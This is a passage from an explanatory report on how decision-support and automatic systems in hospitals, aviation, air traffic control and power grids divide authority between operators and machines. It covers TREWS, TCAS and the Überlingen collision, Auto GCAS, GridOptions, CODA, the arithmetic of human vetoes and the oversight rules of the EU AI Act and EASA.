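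Among patients with sepsis, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner, at the median, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may have been quicker to confirm alerts for cases they had already recognised and would have treated sooner anyway. Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded the company that sells the system, which is another reason to want independent trials.

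Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to evaluate and confirm later ones, whereas in the laboratory study, brief automated assistance made people less willing to accept more of it. But as with the Microsoft developers, clinicians who like the tool may simply use it more.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians saw themselves as working with TREWS rather than being replaced by it in making judgements. Their trust grew through experience and the endorsement of experts rather than through detailed knowledge of machine learning. Signallers who understood ARS intervened less, which is compatible with this finding because the two groups needed to understand different things. A doctor can check an alert by examining the patient, whereas a signaller who cannot tell what ARS will do next has nothing to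 check until it has acted.

TREWS is a good example of an aid that people use readily when it leaves the decision with them. It doesn't prove that they use it for that reason, because no comparable hospital ran a version that ordered the antibiotics itself.

### When the advisory and the controller disagree

An aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, is used when planning has already failed. It communicates with the equipment on the other aircraft so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other an advisory to descend. This works only if neither crew does the opposite of its advisory. The controller on the ground is not involved and may not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it.

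On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller handling the area, at the Zurich centre, was working at two positions, and some of his equipment was out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

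The Tupolev's crew had already begun to obey the controller. One pilot pointed out that the system's advisory was to climb, and another replied that the controller was taking them down. The controller, who knew nothing of the advisories, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided about 36 seconds after the first advisory to climb or descend, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

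A normal response to TCAS at the time was to begin climbing or descending within five seconds, at about 1,500 feet per minute. At that rate, each aircraft would have moved more than 700 feet in the remaining time, in opposite directions. The controller's instruction would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft collided because the two crews followed incompatible plans, though each plan was sound by itself.

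The Tupolev's crew preferred the controller's instruction, which had come before the advisory and which they were already carrying out, so this was not simply a case of pilots rejecting a machine in favour of their own judgement. Their rules did not clearly tell them to do otherwise. Germany's accident investigators criticised the guidance on TCAS in their 2004 report as incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual stressed the controller's instructions and described TCAS as an additional aid.

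There had been a warning eighteen months earlier, in January 2001, when a controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told one to descend just as TCAS was telling it to climb. Its captain followed the controller, while the other aircraft descended as TCAS directed. The two aircraft narrowly missed each other, and the violent manoeuvres injured about 100 people.

The International Civil Aviation Organization decided in 2003 that a pilot must follow a TCAS advisory to climb or descend even when it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

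The rule also relieves the controller of responsibility for separating an aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre while the pilot departs from a clearance to follow TCAS. This removes the bind that Woods described, at least for the controller, who would otherwise have to answer for a manoeuvre that a computer chose and a pilot flew. Pilots have some protection too, because nobody can reasonably blame them for preferring the advisory.

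TCAS stayed at level 4 on the ten-level scale and the equipment did not change, but pilots became much less free to refuse. A designer or manager who looks only at the scale would miss this transfer of authority. Pilots' obedience is also hard to use as a measure of their attitude to automation, because a pilot who follows TCAS today may trust it or may just be following the rule.

### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

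The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the recovery manoeuvre itself. It continually compares the predicted path of an F-16 with the terrain below. When the path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The pilot can stop the recovery at any time and, if disoriented, can also start one by hand.

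Engineers had been working on the idea since at least 1983. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, reports that pilots resisted it fiercely despite the lives it could save. Joseph Lyons, who has studied pilots' trust in the system, said in Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots did not at first like technology that takes full control of their aircraft. Among decision aids in daily use, this is the clearest case of operators resisting where the weaker claim predicts they will.

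Pilots also had practical reasons to worry. Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and a needless pull-up could spoil an attack or send the plane towards another aircraft. Pilots so rarely come close to hitting the ground by accident that needless recoveries could outnumber necessary ones even if the system seldom erred, just as false alarms can outnumber true ones with an accurate conflict detector.

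The designers reduced this problem by making the system wait until the last moment. An earlier recovery could be gentler, but it would interrupt more pilots who were about to pull up themselves. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided nuisance activations, whether it recovered the aircraft the way a pilot would, and whether training let pilots verify its reliability. Recovering the way a pilot would is close to strategic conformance, although a pilot flying toward the ground has far fewer reasonable solutions than a controller with two converging aircraft.

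Test pilots are used to judging unfinished equipment, so their views may not represent those of a squadron. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, therefore studied operational fighter pilots, and Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, reported on the first year of a longer study. In interviews, F-16 pilots described how their opinions of Auto-GCAS had developed, what they had heard about it and whether it had changed how they flew. They generally trusted it, partly because of reports that it had saved lives. A display that shows when an automatic recovery is approaching could also affect how they flew, and a pilot who flies by that cue may come to use an emergency system as a routine guide.

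The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes it, claims at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The laboratory also says that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. If both percentages are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

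Lives saved are the best reason to fit the system, but they are poor evidence that pilots accept it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and survived because the aircraft recovered by itself. An unconscious pilot cannot accept or refuse a recovery. To measure acceptance, researchers would need to know how often conscious pilots stop a recovery or disable the system, and whether they were right to do so.

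Military organisations are now choosing more automation of this kind. The US Navy's Super Hornet and Growler aircraft had a system that warned pilots when they were at risk of hitting the ground and gave guidance on avoiding it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reported on plans to automate the recovery, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* later reported that installation would begin. A warning leaves the decision to the pilot, but it cannot help a pilot who has passed out. Lawmakers had pressed for the change, so the Navy's decision does not by itself show that its pilots want the system.

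### Several causes at once

Pilots' opinion of Auto GCAS improved after designers had limited needless recoveries and made the manoeuvre resemble a pilot's own, and as trainers demonstrated the system, researchers asked pilots for their views, and word spread of people it had saved. Any of these could have changed opinions, so the improvement does not show that pilots will accept a loss of authority once they see the benefits. The system's authority to take the controls stayed the same throughout, so losing authority cannot have been enough to keep pilots hostile, but it may still have caused much of the original hostility.

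ARS has the opposite problem. It sets routes without the signaller's approval, gives no notice of its next route and performs poorly during disruption. A signaller who blocks it might object to any of these. If engineers added a display of the next route and interventions fell, missing information was probably part of the problem. But the display would also give signallers a better chance to overrule ARS in time, so it would increase their practical authority as well as inform them.

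Loss of authority is an unlikely explanation for resistance to URET, because the tool took no authority away. Bolic's study supports poor fit with controllers' ways of working as the explanation, but poor fit can be hard to distinguish from false alarms. A controller who prefers to wait sees a warning about a conflict that would have resolved itself as a false alarm, while one who likes to plan sees it as useful early notice. An observer could equally blame weak training, because better training might have persuaded the first controller to plan further ahead.

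The systems are also hard to compare overall. Researchers watched signallers at work, counted clinicians' responses to alerts and interviewed fighter pilots. The evidence from Überlingen is a single accident, and accident investigators do not collect the many uneventful occasions on which crews followed TCAS. These findings share no common scale, so 9 per cent of a signaller's time cannot be ranked as more or less resistance than clinicians' failure to confirm 62 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

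Systems that last long enough for researchers to study also look more acceptable than a typical new system, because employers may withdraw tools that operators reject completely, and operators who cannot bear a new system may leave. Where the employer makes a tool compulsory, its use is even weaker evidence that operators are willing to use it.

A staged introduction could separate some of these causes. A rail operator might give half its control centres a display of the next route, and independently choose half to let signallers approve ARS's decisions about late trains, so that some centres had both changes, some one and some neither. If approval reduced interventions even where signallers already had the display, lack of authority would explain the interventions better than lack of information. The researchers would also have to measure delays, since fewer interventions would be no benefit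 if the trains ran later.

### Planning ahead and the last few seconds

Systems that act just before a collision have much more authority than URET or TREWS, yet pilots now generally accept them, probably partly because so little time is left. A controller with ten minutes to spare can choose among several safe solutions and may know something the computer doesn't, such as a plan to turn one aircraft again later. A pilot about to hit a hill has one good option and may not have time to take it, so the computer makes a decision the pilot was about to miss rather than taking over one the pilot enjoys or makes well.

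Pilots also have no reason to dispute the system's goal of avoiding the ground, whereas two competent signallers can disagree about which late train should go first. The system takes away little of the pilot's work, because a recovery lasts seconds and may never happen in a career. A planning tool that made decisions all day would deprive operators of far more practice and interest.

These differences suggest that operators resist automation less when it acts rarely, serves a goal they share and intervenes only when they can no longer act well themselves. TCAS and Auto GCAS meet all three conditions, so they do not show which one matters most. Urgency alone does not justify giving a machine the decision. The Patriot crews also had only seconds, but their system had to determine whether an aircraft was hostile, and it was sometimes wrong. Auto GCAS has an easier task because terrain does not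 move and does not have to be identified as friendly or hostile.

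## Designing decision support around authority

Most supervisory decisions are less urgent than avoiding a collision, so designers have more ways to divide them between operator and computer. The table compares six of these ways. Some entries rest on the surveys and experiments already described, but the entries on skill are mostly expectations, because few studies follow operators long enough to measure what they forget.

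| Arrangement | Speed | Operator's workload | Acceptance | Skill kept | Protection against error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display shows what is possible, operator chooses | Slow | High | Probably high | Most | Shows unsafe choices, but not which safe one is best |
| Several options with evidence, operator chooses | Fairly slow | Moderate, since comparing takes effort | Designers claim it, with no figures | Judgement, less so searching | Good if a sound option is on the list |
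| One recommendation, operator approves | Faster | Lower | Fairly high in experiments | Less | Weak if operators approve wrong advice |
| Computer acts unless vetoed | Fast, even if nobody answers | Low until the operator disagrees | Lower in surveys | Little | Depends on having time to veto |
| Computer handles whole flights | Fast for those flights | Lower, except where flights interact | Depends on which flights | Kept for hard flights | Weak where the two sets of flights meet |
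| Computer acts and nobody can veto | Fastest | Lowest | Lowest for planning tasks | Least | The machine's own reliability |

The lower rows are faster mainly because the system does not wait for the operator, who might have caught a mistake. Designers can combine rows, for example by requiring the operator's approval for difficult cases and allowing a veto for routine ones.

### Showing the limits without choosing

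Researchers at Delft University of Technology developed the Solution Space Diagram to show controllers which headings and speeds are safe without recommending any of them. When the controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears. Each point in the ring represents a possible velocity, with its direction from the centre showing the heading and its distance showing the speed. Shading covers every velocity that would bring the aircraft too close to another one, assuming the other keeps its course and speed. If the aircraft's current velocity lies in the shading, there is a conflict, and changing to any unshaded velocity in the ring resolves it.

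The computer works out the shading by subtracting the other aircraft's velocity from each velocity the selected aircraft could adopt. This gives the selected aircraft's movement relative to the other. The two will pass within five nautical miles if that relative movement points within an angle α of the other aircraft, where sin α = 5/d and d is the distance between them in nautical miles.

Suppose two aircraft, both flying at 480 knots, will reach the same point at the same time on paths that cross at right angles. The controller wants to turn one of them without changing its speed. Here, a turn of θ degrees rotates the direction of their relative motion by θ/2, so the turn must be larger than 2α.

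| Time to the crossing | Distance apart | Turns that are too small |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 91 nautical miles | Up to 6.3 degrees either way |
| 4 minutes | 45 nautical miles | Up to 12.7 degrees either way |
| 2 minutes | 23 nautical miles | Up to 25.5 degrees either way |

The controller sees the shaded band on the diagram widen as the aircraft approach each other. A third aircraft adds its own band. If that band covers right turns of 5 to 20 degrees, a 10-degree right turn would solve one conflict but cause another. The controller can see this before speaking to the pilot.

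Because the diagram doesn't recommend solutions, it can't conflict with the controller's plan. A controller who intends to turn an aircraft twice can put it on a shaded heading for a minute and then correct the heading, whereas the adaptive system tested at Delft classed such first turns as mistakes. The controller also keeps practising how to find solutions.

The diagram can still influence which solution a controller chooses. Its designers decide how much separation to require and whether to show altitude changes, and in an earlier experiment, trainees with a richer display solved more conflicts by changing speed. The shading can also be wrong if another aircraft is about to turn at a waypoint. A controller with ten conflicts to solve may prefer to be given adequate solutions rather than study ten diagrams. IJtsma and colleagues favoured tools of this kind over advisories, but they did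 not compare the two.

### Several options with evidence for and against

Some problems have too many possible solutions for a person to search. A line on an electricity grid is congested when it carries more power than its limit, or would if another component failed. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) puts the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €2.9 billion in 2024. Operators can relieve a congested line by changing the connections inside substations so that power takes another route, which is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output. But *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) calculates that a single test grid has up to 2 to the power of 532 configurations, and *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that grid operators still make minimal use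 of this kind of rerouting.

GridOptions narrows the choice for operators at TenneT, which runs high-voltage grids in the Netherlands and Germany. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a first version that covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. It plans one day at a time, using forecasts available the evening before.

The full method first calculates the load on the lines for every permitted configuration, both with everything working and with each component out of service in turn. It discards configurations that would overload a line and favours those that remain safe for many hours. Next it joins configurations into day-long strategies, trying many weightings of five aims. Two aims concern the load on the lines, and three concern keeping the switching simple. Finally, it groups the strategies by the substations they change, because the best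 20 might otherwise all be small variations on one idea. Picking the best few from each group leaves 20 to 30 strategies.

For each strategy, the operator sees the highest line load in every hour, the number of substations to change and how far the layout departs from normal. In one published example, the normal layout needs no switching but would leave lines overloaded for many hours if a component failed. An alternative removes all but one of these overloads by switching two substations in the morning. The operator has to judge whether removing them is worth the switching, perhaps using information the computer did not have.

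Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call this approach evaluative AI. The computer gives evidence for and against a range of options, whereas an operator can only accept or reject an ordinary recommendation. The researchers argue that evaluative AI draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both overreliance and disuse. This is plausible, but they cite no measurements of overreliance or disuse from GridOptions.

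A ranked list of options gives the computer more influence, because an operator in a hurry may treat the top entry as the answer. In the AlphaZero demonstration, the computer searched for ways to relieve an overload and ranked the best ones, and the operator could simulate each before choosing. GridOptions lets operators sort the strategies by different aims, so the top strategy depends on their current priorities.

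The published results are more about the grid than the operators. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the tool's strategies are significantly better than the ones operators usually consider. They say that involving operators throughout development helped gain their acceptance, but they don't report how often operators chose one of the tool's strategies, how long they took to choose or whether they chose well.

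For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators during two half-shifts, when the tool was still early in development. Operators consulted it to compare its options with their own judgement. This suggests that they used it as a second opinion, although two half-shifts are too few to establish what they normally do.

The first deployment also limited what the method could do so that the tool would be easier to use. A new set of strategies every day would have overloaded operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before applying it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist and recalculated only the effects of those strategies each day. The full search runs separately, and the team updates the shortlist less often, for instance monthly, after discussing new strategies with operators. Operators choose from strategies they know,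 but the best one for an unusual day may not be on the list, and whoever maintains the list has some of the decision authority.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues developed their framework in AI4REALNET, a European project covering power grids, railways and air traffic. It has three modes:

- In AI-assisted full human control, the computer may analyse the problem and suggest actions, but a person carries them out.
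- In joint decision-making, the person and the computer can each observe, decide and act, and each must know what the other is doing.
- In full AI-based control, the person directs self-contained automatic functions and ideally never has to intervene in their workings, but can take over in detail after a fault.

GridOptions works only in the first mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT tries the other modes. They also suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the computer's. This could protect the planning skill that the present tool may weaken. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) warned that persuasive recommendations could gradually lead operators to lose their expertise, and recommended that operators regularly practise solving problems by hand.

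### Giving whole flights to the computer

With all these tools, the person and the computer work on the same problem, but the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre plans to divide the traffic between them. The centre handles flights above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. It is developing an airspace in which a computer would control simple, routine flights while controllers keep the complex ones.

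*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) reports experiments with the centre's controllers on which flights the computer should take. In the first simulation, the system suggested flights to delegate, but the controllers mostly ignored the suggestions. That does not mean they rejected automation, since they were free to delegate any other flight.

Most of these controllers rejected a geographical split, in which the computer would handle all the traffic in one sector and the controller all the traffic in another. They preferred to allocate flights according to how the flights interact. Putting flights that are likely to affect each other under the same party can reduce the number of conflicts in which neither party can direct both aircraft. If a controller and a computer each have 10 of the 20 flights in a sector, 100 of the 190 possible pairs contain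 one flight from each. If any two flights were equally likely to conflict, more than half of the conflicts would involve one of the controller's flights and one of the computer's.

To allocate flights this way, the system has to recognise which ones are complex. In another experiment, de Rooij added one flight at a time to snapshots of real traffic and asked controllers how complex it was. Their answers differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights. He concluded that an allocation scheme may not need tuning to each controller, which would make it easier to build than personalised conflict advice.

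The last and most realistic experiment compared allocation by interaction with a simpler scheme that allocated whole traffic flows. Controllers preferred allocation by interaction, and it was slightly more efficient. In the French experiments, by contrast, controllers disliked the arrangement that seemed safest. De Rooij also found that the computer should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and should take into account the constraints in agreements between neighbouring centres. Otherwise, the controller and the computer may each make plans the other does not predict, which creates more mixed conflicts.

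Flight allocation should help controllers stay in practice with difficult traffic, but it also removes the easy flights that trainees learn on and that give experienced controllers a rest. A controller left with only complex flights may find each one harder than before, even with fewer of them, so the number of flights a controller handles is a poor measure of how much work the computer saves.

### Delegation that changes with workload

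CODA, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, lets a computer assistant take on more work when the controller needs help. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) specifies three modes. In Manual, the assistant only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval, which is management by consent. In Proactive-Strong, it takes over the task, tells the controller immediately and gives them a short time to veto, which is management by exception.

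Three measures determine the mode: the complexity of the traffic, the controller's task load, and the controller's mental state, which the system estimates from physiological signals and behaviour. For each one, the system rates both the present situation and its forecast as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), then combines them:

score = (weight on present × present rating) + (weight on forecast × forecast rating)

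The weights add up to 1. If the present counts for 0.6 and the forecast for 0.4, traffic that is medium (2) now and forecast to be high (3) gets a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The system uses the highest of the three scores, so heavy traffic can trigger more help even if the controller seems relaxed. With an invented threshold of 2.2, a score of 2.4 would move the assistant from Manual to Proactive-Light if it lasted long enough. To keep the assistant from switching back and forth, the score must fall below a lower threshold, perhaps 1.8, before the assistant returns to Manual.

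Whatever the mode, written rules limit what the assistant may take over.

| Task | The assistant may help | The controller keeps the task |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an aircraft's transponder code | In routine cases | In abnormal or safety-critical situations |
| Changing speed | To smooth the flow of traffic | To keep aircraft apart |
| Offering a direct route | To shorten a flight that is free of conflicts | To solve or avoid a conflict |
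| Detecting and resolving conflicts | Never takes over | Always |

Authority over an action depends on its purpose, so the same speed change may be up to either the controller or the computer assistant. This principle is sensible, but the assistant cannot always determine why a controller would want an aircraft to slow down. The rules therefore also bar it from taking over tasks for any flight in a detected or suspected conflict. Controllers say they want to keep the work that these limits reserve for them.

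The specification's most cautious rules concern the estimate of the controller's mental state. The assistant cannot enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable estimate, and if the estimate is lost, it drops from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light and then to Manual. A failed sensor could therefore return tasks to the controller during the busiest part of the shift. The specification also allows the assistant to stay in Proactive-Light without the estimate if the operating organisation's safety policy permits it, which seems the better choice when traffic is heavy.

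All of this is a specification, and Veyrié and colleagues present the expected relief from routine work as a design aim. They held workshops with expert controllers to find out what kinds of delegation the controllers would accept. They cite a separate paper by Bonelli and colleagues for preliminary trials with people. Their own paper does not establish that the assistant reduces workload, improves safety or lets a controller handle more flights.

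### The case for removing the veto

All these designs let a person overrule the computer, at least for the decisions that matter most. The case against this is that once a machine is reliable enough, human intervention may do more harm than good.

Suppose a machine makes a wrong decision with probability e. The operator catches and corrects a share c of those errors, but also replaces a share w of the machine's correct decisions with wrong ones. The veto reduces the total number of errors only if:

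e × c > (1 − e) × w

If the operator catches half of the machine's errors, the veto breaks even at the following rates.

| Machine's error rate | Share of correct decisions the operator can afford to spoil |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000 |

An operator who spoils 1 decision in 200 improves the first machine's results, makes no net difference to the second's and makes the third's much worse. Waiting for the operator can also do harm, because an overloaded line remains at risk until somebody acts. In the simplified Delft simulation, full automation created fewer additional conflicts than people did when working with the same system's advice.

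A veto can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors, if the operator's mistakes waste a few minutes of flight and the machine's rare mistakes cause collisions. The calculation also assumes that the operator keeps catching half of the errors, which is unlikely if years of supervision dull their attention and skill. If operators approve everything, the veto neither prevents nor causes errors, and it mainly determines who gets blamed for them.

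Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do it. To avoid this, an organisation can either remove the operators' veto and take responsibility for the machine's decisions itself, or give operators enough time, information and practice to use the veto well. That information includes explanations of the machine's recommendations. Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austro Control says in *Automate to illuminate*, a magazine article from the air traffic industry's trade body, CANSO, that controllers who cannot see why a tool recommends an action will either under-use it or trust it too much.

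Removing the veto also requires strong evidence that the machine is reliable. After n independent cases without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a machine errs less than once in 1,000 decisions, an organisation would therefore need about 3,000 correct decisions in a row, under conditions like those the machine will meet in service. Ordinary traffic can provide that many quickly, but unusual emergencies happen too rarely to do so. Trampitsch-Vink recommends testing systems on large sets of historical data and running them alongside operators before activating them.

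People can still oversee a machine after losing the power to veto each decision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Through systemic oversight, people may notice a gradual decline in performance that no operator would see in a single decision, but too late to help the person harmed by the first error. It therefore suits a machine that decides the order of trains at a junction better than one that fires missiles.

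### What European rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act limits how far an organisation can go in removing human control. As Gaube and colleagues explain, it requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, so as to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

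- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision in advance, so management by exception could be lawful if operators had enough time and information to intervene. A fifteen-second veto that nobody can use properly would be harder to defend, because the article requires effective oversight. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

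These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

The list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. It is debatable whether this covers a planning tool such as GridOptions, which only informs an operator's choice. The list does not include air traffic control. Under the Act, the European Commission must instead take the same requirements into account when it makes aviation safety rules about AI.

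The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its own classification in a 2024 concept paper. Unlike the ten-level scale, this classification explicitly states how much authority the user has.

| EASA level | What the AI system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the choice of action | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under the user's direction | Full |
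| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user able to override it when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The Solution Space Diagram would be at level 1A and a conflict advisory at 1B. Veyrié and colleagues associate level 2B with reallocating tasks in real time while the person and the system keep a shared picture of the situation. They do not claim that CODA is a mature level 2B system. The concept paper is guidance for developers and does not by itself authorise anyone to use a system at a given level.

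Like the older scale, EASA's classification describes only formal authority. A controller at level 1B counts as having full authority even when they approve every advisory without reading it.

### One overload under two designs

Koster watched a TenneT operator deal with an overload that was not in the forecast. When the load on one part of the grid reached 110 per cent, the operator kept watching and looked for a backup plan. Alarms sounded at 120 per cent. The operator thought of two ways to reroute the power and tested each in a simulation, but neither relieved the overload enough.

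Suppose that a future version of GridOptions could work from live measurements and offer options within a minute. With invented figures, the operator might see this:

| Option | Highest load afterwards | Time to take effect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 120% | None | The overload continues |
| Switch substation A | 104% | 2 minutes | A small overload remains |
| Switch substations A and B | 93% | 5 minutes | Two substations leave their normal layout |
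| Reduce a power station's output | 90% | 30 minutes | It costs money and needs the producer's agreement |

Switching both substations looks best, but the operator knows that a maintenance crew is working at substation B. Koster notes that switching can endanger people nearby, so operators must coordinate it with staff on site. The operator therefore switches substation A and phones the power station, a combination that was not on the list. This reduces the overload quickly and should end it within half an hour, but the operator spent three minutes comparing options while the grid was at risk.

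Under management by exception, the computer chooses to switch both substations and announces that it will start in one minute. If there is no crew at substation B, this works better because the overload ends after six minutes even if the operator is busy with something else. If the crew is there and the operator is watching, the operator can protect them with a veto but then has to find another solution. If the crew is there and the operator is on the phone, the computer switches substation B with people beside the equipment.

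The designers could prevent this by connecting the computer to the maintenance schedule and requiring approval for any substation where people are working. That would keep most of the speed, provided the schedule is right and the crew has not stayed late. The computer would also need rules for the power station. According to Koster, when the grid is in a state of alert, TenneT's operators can only request or buy a reduction in output, but in an emergency they can order one without the producer's consent. Before letting a computer order a reduction by itself, TenneT would have to decide whether the computer could also declare the emergency.
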